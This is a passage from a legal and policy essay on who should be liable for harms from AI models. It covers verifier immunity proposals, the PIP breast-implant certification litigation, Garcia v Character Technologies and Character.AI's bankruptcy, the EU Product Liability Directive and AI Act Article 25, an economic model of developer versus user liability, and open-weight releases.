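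The strongest objection is that immunity leaves injured people with nothing. The committee imagined a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the original SB 813, the family could not have sued the company or the developer. The committee added that companies would have a reason not to look for faults, because their findings might be used to prove intent. Consumer lawyers argued that immunity was unnecessary because a company can already tell a court that it followed a good standard. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, objected that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague.

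*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) reports that American courts usually treat compliance with safety regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. Legislatures may decide otherwise, but the article advises caution, partly because regulation can fall behind the technology and companies can influence regulators. A private certificate deserves no more weight than compliance with a public regulation, and probably less. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed schemes could protect AI companies more than the public.

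### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

Europe has already used private certification for a dangerous product, breast implants. EU law required manufacturers to have a private "notified body" check their designs and quality systems, and the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, until French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went into liquidation, and its insurance covered only surgeries performed in France, so many women sued TÜV.

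One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who wanted €40,000. TÜV had inspected PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court said that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national law to decide when a careless one must compensate them. Schmitt then lost in Germany's highest civil court.

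French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013 and ordered provisional payments of €3,000 to each of the women in the case. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, and in 2018 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, set aside the reversal. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that TÜV had been negligent, though only from September 2006. PIP's purchases of approved gel did not match the number of implants it made, which was an important point in the litigation. Disputes over which women qualified for compensation continued after the 2021 ruling.

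Supporters of private verifiers can fairly say that PIP deceived its certifier, and that the remedy is better inspection. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires surprise audits at least once every five years, and the FRONTIER Act would similarly give AI verifiers access to a lab's unredacted records at any time. But the PIP case is bad evidence for immunity. TÜV had relevant expertise and fairly detailed rules to follow, yet its certificate remained in force while PIP sold implants filled with the wrong gel. An audit of a lab's internal controls could miss a dangerous model in much the same way.

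The women with PIP implants sued the certifier because the manufacturer had no money. The FRONTIER Act would prevent victims of an AI catastrophe from suing the verifier, but its verification rules cover only very large labs, which will usually have more money than their verifiers. Protecting the verifier is therefore tolerable as long as victims can still sue the lab. If the harm bankrupted the lab, victims would be worse off than the women with PIP implants, who could at least sue a solvent certifier.

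### One injury under three rules

Suppose a verifier certifies a model in January after testing whether it can help with weapons or cyberattacks. In June the lab adds a feature that reads a diabetic user's glucose monitor and suggests insulin doses. The lab's staff warn that the model sometimes confuses the two common units for blood sugar, but the lab releases the feature anyway. A man takes far too much insulin and suffers brain damage. The verifier has done nothing wrong, because nobody asked it to test the model's medical advice.

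Full immunity, as in the original SB 813, would probably defeat the man's claim. The defence depended on whether the model was certified when he was injured, not on whether anyone had tested for that kind of harm. He could argue that the new feature needed a new certificate, and he might win if the verifier's rules required one. Otherwise the staff's warning would help him only if it proved intentional misconduct, but it shows carelessness at most.

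The staff's warning would probably be enough to overcome a rebuttable presumption, and the plaintiff would then have to prove negligence. He would have had to prove it anyway, so the presumption has less effect than its name suggests. It matters more where the law would otherwise help him, for example by presuming the lab negligent because it broke a safety statute, as Ramona Rath did when her brakes failed. The presumption would also hurt him if the staff had given their warning aloud and nobody had written it down, which would give labs another reason to keep poor records.

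If the certificate counts only as evidence, the lab can show it to the jury, which should give it little weight because it concerned weapons and hacking, not insulin. Connecticut's rule is better because it would keep the certificate out of the trial. California's new law has no such limit, so the lab's lawyers could try to impress the jury with an irrelevant audit unless the judge stopped them.

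The rules also affect whether the lab fixes the fault. Suppose the fix costs $4 million and would prevent $10 million of expected harm. A lab with full immunity has no financial reason to pay for the fix, apart from its reputation. Without full immunity, it will pay for the fix if victims have more than a 40% chance of winning. A certificate that reduced their chance from 60% to 50% would not change the lab's decision, but one that reduced it to 30% would lead the lab to leave the fault in place.

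A certificate could still help a careful lab in court. If the verifier had recently tested the insulin feature and found no fault, a jury might reasonably conclude that the lab had done enough. That gives labs a reason to pay for relevant, up-to-date tests, which blanket immunity would not.

### Applying the five questions

The lab should make the release decision itself because it has the most control, which was the subject of the third question. Only the lab can release or withdraw the model, and it knows more than any verifier about the alternatives to release. A careless release of a very capable model could also cause grave harm that a small verifier could not pay for. The lab should therefore be liable for a careless decision, whatever certificate it holds. It should be liable even if it never promised to protect anyone, although a promise to parents or patients would strengthen their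 claims.

As with any other outside tester, the lab should answer for a verifier's own mistakes only when the verifier did the assessment in the lab's place. It should not be liable for mistakes in a second assessment that the law requires in addition to the lab's own.

If verifiers are immune from suit, a lab might argue that it cannot be vicariously liable for them. This argument fails on the English view, because the lab would have broken its own duty. It might also fail in American courts, which often treat an agent's immunity as personal to the agent. Congress could remove the doubt by stating in the bill that the verifier's immunity does not protect the lab.

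A government veto would not transfer the decision either. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes that a federal body or a licensed verifier should vet the most capable models before release. A lab with permission to release a model could still choose not to, and it might know of a danger that the government had missed. By contrast, if the government orders a lab to withdraw a model and this harms a hospital that depended on it, the lab should not be liable for obeying, as long as it withdrew the model with reasonable care.

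## Deployment through cloud platforms and app makers

Many people who use a lab's model never deal with the lab. A student might use the same model through the lab's own chatbot, a tutoring app, or a system her university rents from a cloud company. If the model gives her dangerous advice, which company is best placed to notice depends on which of these she was using.

### Who controls the model after release

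A lab controls almost everything in its own app, including the filters and user accounts, and can withdraw the model overnight. When an app maker connects its product to the lab's servers, the lab still receives every request but usually doesn't know who typed it. A cloud platform runs the model on its own computers. Amazon has told customers of Bedrock, its platform for other companies' models, that the labs cannot see their prompts or the models' answers, so Amazon has to look for abuse itself. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without going through any of these companies.

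| Task | Lab's own app | Cloud platform | App using the lab's servers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Lab | Lab, plus customer's instructions | Lab, plus app maker's instructions | Lab at first, then anyone who retrains it |
| Filters | Lab | Platform and customer | Lab and app maker | Whoever runs it |
| Age checks | Lab | Customer | App maker | Whoever runs it |
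| Monitoring | Lab | Mainly platform | Lab and app maker | Whoever runs it, if anyone |
| Incident response | Lab | Platform and customer, with the lab's help | App maker and lab | Whoever runs it |
| Withdrawal | Lab | Lab and platform | Lab | Nobody can recall every copy |

The app maker and the lab may each see only part of a problem. If a girl tells a tutoring app that she is 13 and later asks it how to eat almost nothing, the app maker knows her age, but the lab may see only an anonymous question about dieting.

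### Safety tasks in the terms of service

Labs use their terms to assign some of this work to customers. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 covers apps that advise consumers in fields such as law, healthcare and insurance. The customer must have a qualified professional review the advice before the consumer gets it, and must disclose that AI helped to produce it. Anthropic's guidance for services aimed at children mentions age checks, filters and monitoring. OpenAI's business terms leave customers to judge whether the model's answers are accurate enough for their purpose. Meta's licence for its downloadable Llama models goes further, making users solely responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate and requiring them to indemnify Meta if someone else sues it over that use.

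Labs can reasonably leave much of this to app makers, since a lab cannot check the ages of pupils who use another company's app. But if a lab requires app makers to have a doctor review medical advice, it will not know whether they do unless it checks.

The terms also bind only the companies that accept them. A patient injured by an app never agreed that the lab could leave safety to the app maker. In court, she could use the terms as evidence that the lab had foreseen the danger.

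### Why an app maker is usually not a contractor

A hirer pays a contractor to do some work, but a lab doesn't pay an app maker; the app maker pays the lab. An app maker that sets up the model carelessly is careless in its own business, just as a baker who burns bread is careless in the bakery's business and not the flour mill's. The lab hasn't handed over any of its functions, so a non-delegable duty hardly applies.

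One exception would be a lab that promised parents it would watch for signs of self-harm wherever children use its model, then left the watching to app makers. The lab would have handed over its own task, although its users may not be in its care in the sense that English courts require. Cloud platforms are also closer to contractors, because they sell the lab's model and look for abuse that the lab cannot see. If the platform's contract with the lab requires those checks, the platform is partly working for the lab.

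Product liability is more useful in most of these cases. It applies to companies that sell or distribute a defective product, so an injured person does not have to show that one company was working for another, or find out whether a labeller, a tester or an employee introduced the defect.

### Garcia v Character Technologies

The best-known American case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI's platform. The founders had worked on similar technology at Google and returned there in 2024.

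In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims in *Garcia*, which Ramakrishnan describes as the first major injury case about this kind of chatbot. The judge held that the chatbot was a product for claims about alleged defects in the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had supplied a component and taken a substantial part in building it into the app. If that argument succeeded, a lab could be liable for another company's chatbot without having hired anyone.

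No court decided whether it was right. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case and several other families' lawsuits on undisclosed terms. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's view of what Garcia could try to prove, and American law on whether software is a product remains unsettled.

Product liability may also be a poor fit for some complaints. Under California's jury instructions on design defects, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors must weigh a product's risks against its benefits and consider a safer design. This test fits poorly when the complaint is that the lab's staff failed to notice a user planning an attack. The model might have been well designed, so the claimant would do better to allege negligence.

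#### When the app maker goes bankrupt

Character.AI later filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, on 12 October 2026, and planned to sell or license all or substantially all of its assets (the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). The company, which blamed high development costs, had more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney (Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). In early December, it announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval.

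That is not enough to pay everyone. In an American bankruptcy, people with injury claims generally rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the case, and a buyer can often take the business free of old claims. Character.AI did not blame the lawsuits, so its failure is poor evidence that liability ruins app makers. It is better evidence that a right to sue only the app maker may soon be worth little. (Character.AI had trained models of its own, so it was partly a lab too.)

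The sale also raised a safety problem because the assets on offer included users' private conversations, as Jones (2026) explained in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. In a test by consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist had promised that whatever the user shared "stays just between you and me". State attorneys general told the court that it needed to address the protection of minors before any sale of data (Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*). Character.AI has since said that the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data.

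### The EU's new product liability rules

European claimants will soon have clearer rules. EU countries must bring the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The 1985 directive will still cover products put on the market before then, so a model released in November 2026 stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

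The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product whether people download it or use it through the cloud, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Claimants do not have to prove that anyone was careless, and they need no earlier relationship with the manufacturer, so bystanders can claim too.

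Suppose a small French company sells a diet app built on an American lab's model, and the app tells a woman with kidney disease to take a dangerous amount of potassium. The French company is the app's manufacturer. If a defect in the model made the app defective, the lab is also liable, as the manufacturer of a component. The woman can then recover full compensation from either company, so she can still sue the lab if the French company goes bankrupt. No contract between the two can reduce what they owe her.

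The lab would have a defence if it proved that the fault lay in the app's design, for example because the French company had instructed the model never to mention doctors. It could also argue that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although countries may restrict that defence. That argument would be hard to reconcile with one of the Directive's introductory notes, which says that a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour.

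A less certain defence is that the woman was harmed by information, which is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A reader had left grated horseradish on her skin for hours after a column said hours instead of minutes. In the app case, the woman's lawyers could answer that a newspaper only prints advice, whereas the app produced its answer by running software. The Florida judge drew a similar distinction between an app's design and the ideas it expresses, but courts may find that distinction hard to apply when the danger lies in what the app tells people.

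Proof should be easier than in an ordinary negligence claim. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. The man who took ten times the safe dose because of careless labelling would have a much better chance under these rules, because he could base his claim on the defective model instead of tracing the vendor's labels.

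The Directive also limits the common defense that a defect appeared after the sale. A manufacturer that can still update its software is liable for defects its updates cause and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. A lab that runs a model on its own servers will therefore find it hard to argue that the model has left its control.

Companies cannot claim under these rules, and individuals cannot claim for lost money alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission abandoned in 2025, might have helped with some of these losses. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October, while a leading centre-right member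 argued that the AI Act was enough.

### Companies that modify or rebrand an AI system

The AI Act also assigns responsibility, but for duties to regulators, not compensation. Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or adapts an ordinary system to a high-risk purpose. For example, a recruitment firm would become a provider if it made a general chatbot rank job applicants.

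The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. It must still help the new provider, and under amendments made in 2026, that help includes technical documents, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. That makes it too easy for a lab to withhold information about faults that only it knows about. Another paragraph helps a little by requiring a written agreement on information and access between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its model.

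Article 25 applies to systems, so the lab keeps its separate duties for the general-purpose model on which a system is built. A customer that modifies the model itself rarely takes over these duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, discusses a threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original model. If that model was trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the customer would have to use 10<sup>25</sup>. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing, so the amount used is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is.

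### Should the developer or the user pay for AI errors?

Economists have asked which of the two companies should pay. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a professional, such as a doctor, who uses an AI system to choose between a safe option and a risky one. The AI is reliable with probability *ρ*, in which case its advice is correct. Otherwise its advice has a 50% chance of being correct, so the overall probability of correct advice is (1 + *ρ*) / 2. The doctor can pay to check the advice, which exposes some of the errors. The developer can spend money to make the AI more reliable, but customers cannot see whether it has done so.

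In one of their numerical examples, the risky option is worth 4 to the professional. It has a 30% chance of turning out badly, in which case it does 20 of harm to someone else and 4 to the professional's reputation. A check costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of the AI's errors.

If the doctor is liable, she ignores the AI when it is reliable less than about 14% of the time, checks its favourable advice when it is reliable between 14% and 89% of the time, and trusts it above that. These choices are also the best for society. But the developer spends nothing on reliability, because customers will not pay extra for an improvement they cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in reliability, but on these figures the doctor never checks favourable advice, because she risks only her reputation.

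Putting these numbers into the formulas shows that making the doctor liable is better until the AI's starting reliability reaches about 65%, and making the developer liable is better above that. More generally, De Chiara and colleagues find that user liability can be better only when it leads users to check and the checks are worth their cost. For less risky activities, developer liability is always better in their model.

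They also consider making the developer pay only if the doctor has checked. This encourages checking, but some of it may be wasteful, because the doctor may check only to shift liability to the developer. If customers could see how reliable the AI was, making the doctor liable would give everyone the right incentives. Independent tests that customers can understand would therefore strengthen the case for leaving liability with them.

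The model assumes that there is only one developer, that both parties can pay, and that they do not shift the loss by contract. Character.AI's bankruptcy is a good reason to doubt that app makers can pay. The model also describes honest professionals who want correct answers, so it gives little guidance on people who want the AI to help them hurt someone.

### Applying the five questions

The lab should stay liable for the safeguards it trains into a model, however the model reaches the public. If those safeguards fail, the harm could be grave, and an app maker cannot see how the lab trained them. The app maker can add its own filters, but its promise to prevent misuse should not release the lab from liability. When a customer pays to retrain the model on the lab's servers, the lab can test the new version before running it. If the retraining weakens the safeguards and the lab carelessly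 fails to test for this, the lab should be liable.

Monitoring for severe misuse should stay with whoever can see requests from many customers. An attacker might split a cyberattack into small requests and send them through five apps, so that no app maker notices anything odd. The lab can connect the requests if they all pass through its servers, and it should be liable if it does this carelessly, even if it hires another firm to help. If the model runs on a cloud platform, the lab may see none of the requests. Liability can then pass to the platform company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, which holds the records and can pay damages, provided the lab has told it what to look for.

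Businesses will object that they chose a cloud platform to keep their data private, and hospitals and law firms have particularly good reason to want this. Automated checks that send only the most serious cases to a human reviewer would reduce the intrusion, but the reviewer would still see some confidential work. This intrusion is easier to justify for signs of a biological weapon than for ordinary rule-breaking. The app maker should normally be responsible for handling age checks and signs of distress, because it knows more about its users than the lab does.

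Only the lab can retrain a faulty model, so it should decide for itself whether to fix or withdraw it. Its contracts with cloud platforms should let it order a withdrawal there too. App makers have to report faults promptly and install the fix. An app maker that keeps using a faulty version after the lab has offered a safe replacement should be liable for the harm that follows. The lab should give customers as much notice as the danger allows, since a hospital may depend on the old version.

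Fitting the model to a particular use is the app maker's job. A pharmacy chain that builds a dosage adviser knows its customers and can have pharmacists check the answers, while the lab may not know the adviser exists. Liability can pass to the chain if the lab has disclosed the model's known weaknesses.

A start-up selling the same adviser may be unable to pay. In a 2005 article discussed by De Chiara and colleagues, Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier found that making manufacturers pay whatever their customers cannot may be desirable. Applying that rule to every app would push labs to refuse small customers. It makes more sense for uses that could kill or seriously injure people, and labs already single out some of these uses in their terms. A lab could avoid the extra liability by requiring those customers to carry insurance that covers AI.

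### Open weights

When a lab publishes a model's weights, it does not assign the later safety tasks to anyone in particular. Some users will monitor the model carefully and others not at all.

Supporters of open weights have good arguments. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. Researchers can examine the model closely, and small companies need not worry that a lab will raise its prices or switch the model off. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its newest models for all customers, which nobody could have done to a downloaded model. Supporters can also argue that withholding one model achieves little if a rival has published a similar one, and that liability would fall hardest on universities and volunteers.

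The Directive partly reflects this reasoning. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects instead. This rule is fair to the maker of a diet app, who chose the model and earns money from it. It is less clear how the rule applies to a lab that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services, or whose licence restricts who may use them.

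The exemption works badly for severe misuse, because a criminal who downloads a model and removes its safeguards sells no product and probably cannot pay damages. Victims will also struggle to prove which model the criminal used. Ramakrishnan points out that a lab can record how people use a model on its own servers, but not how they use downloaded weights. A lab can therefore make itself harder to sue by choosing the more dangerous way to release its model. Negligence law partly offsets this, since a court may find the lab careless for choosing that method without a good enough reason.

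American product liability may not apply if the lab had no commercial motive. Courts could extend it to such labs, but Ramakrishnan warns that they might then also have to hold a hobbyist liable for putting the model into a free app.

For most open models, it is enough to hold labs responsible for their own carelessness and app makers responsible for the uses they choose. A model that could help someone kill many people needs a stricter approach, because no one can supervise every copy or be relied on to pay for the harm. The lab must then be held responsible for the decision to publish. A court should ask whether the lab tested the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them, and whether it tried limited access first. The lab may fairly defend itself by proving that equally dangerous models were already available, which the first lab to publish such a model could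 not do.
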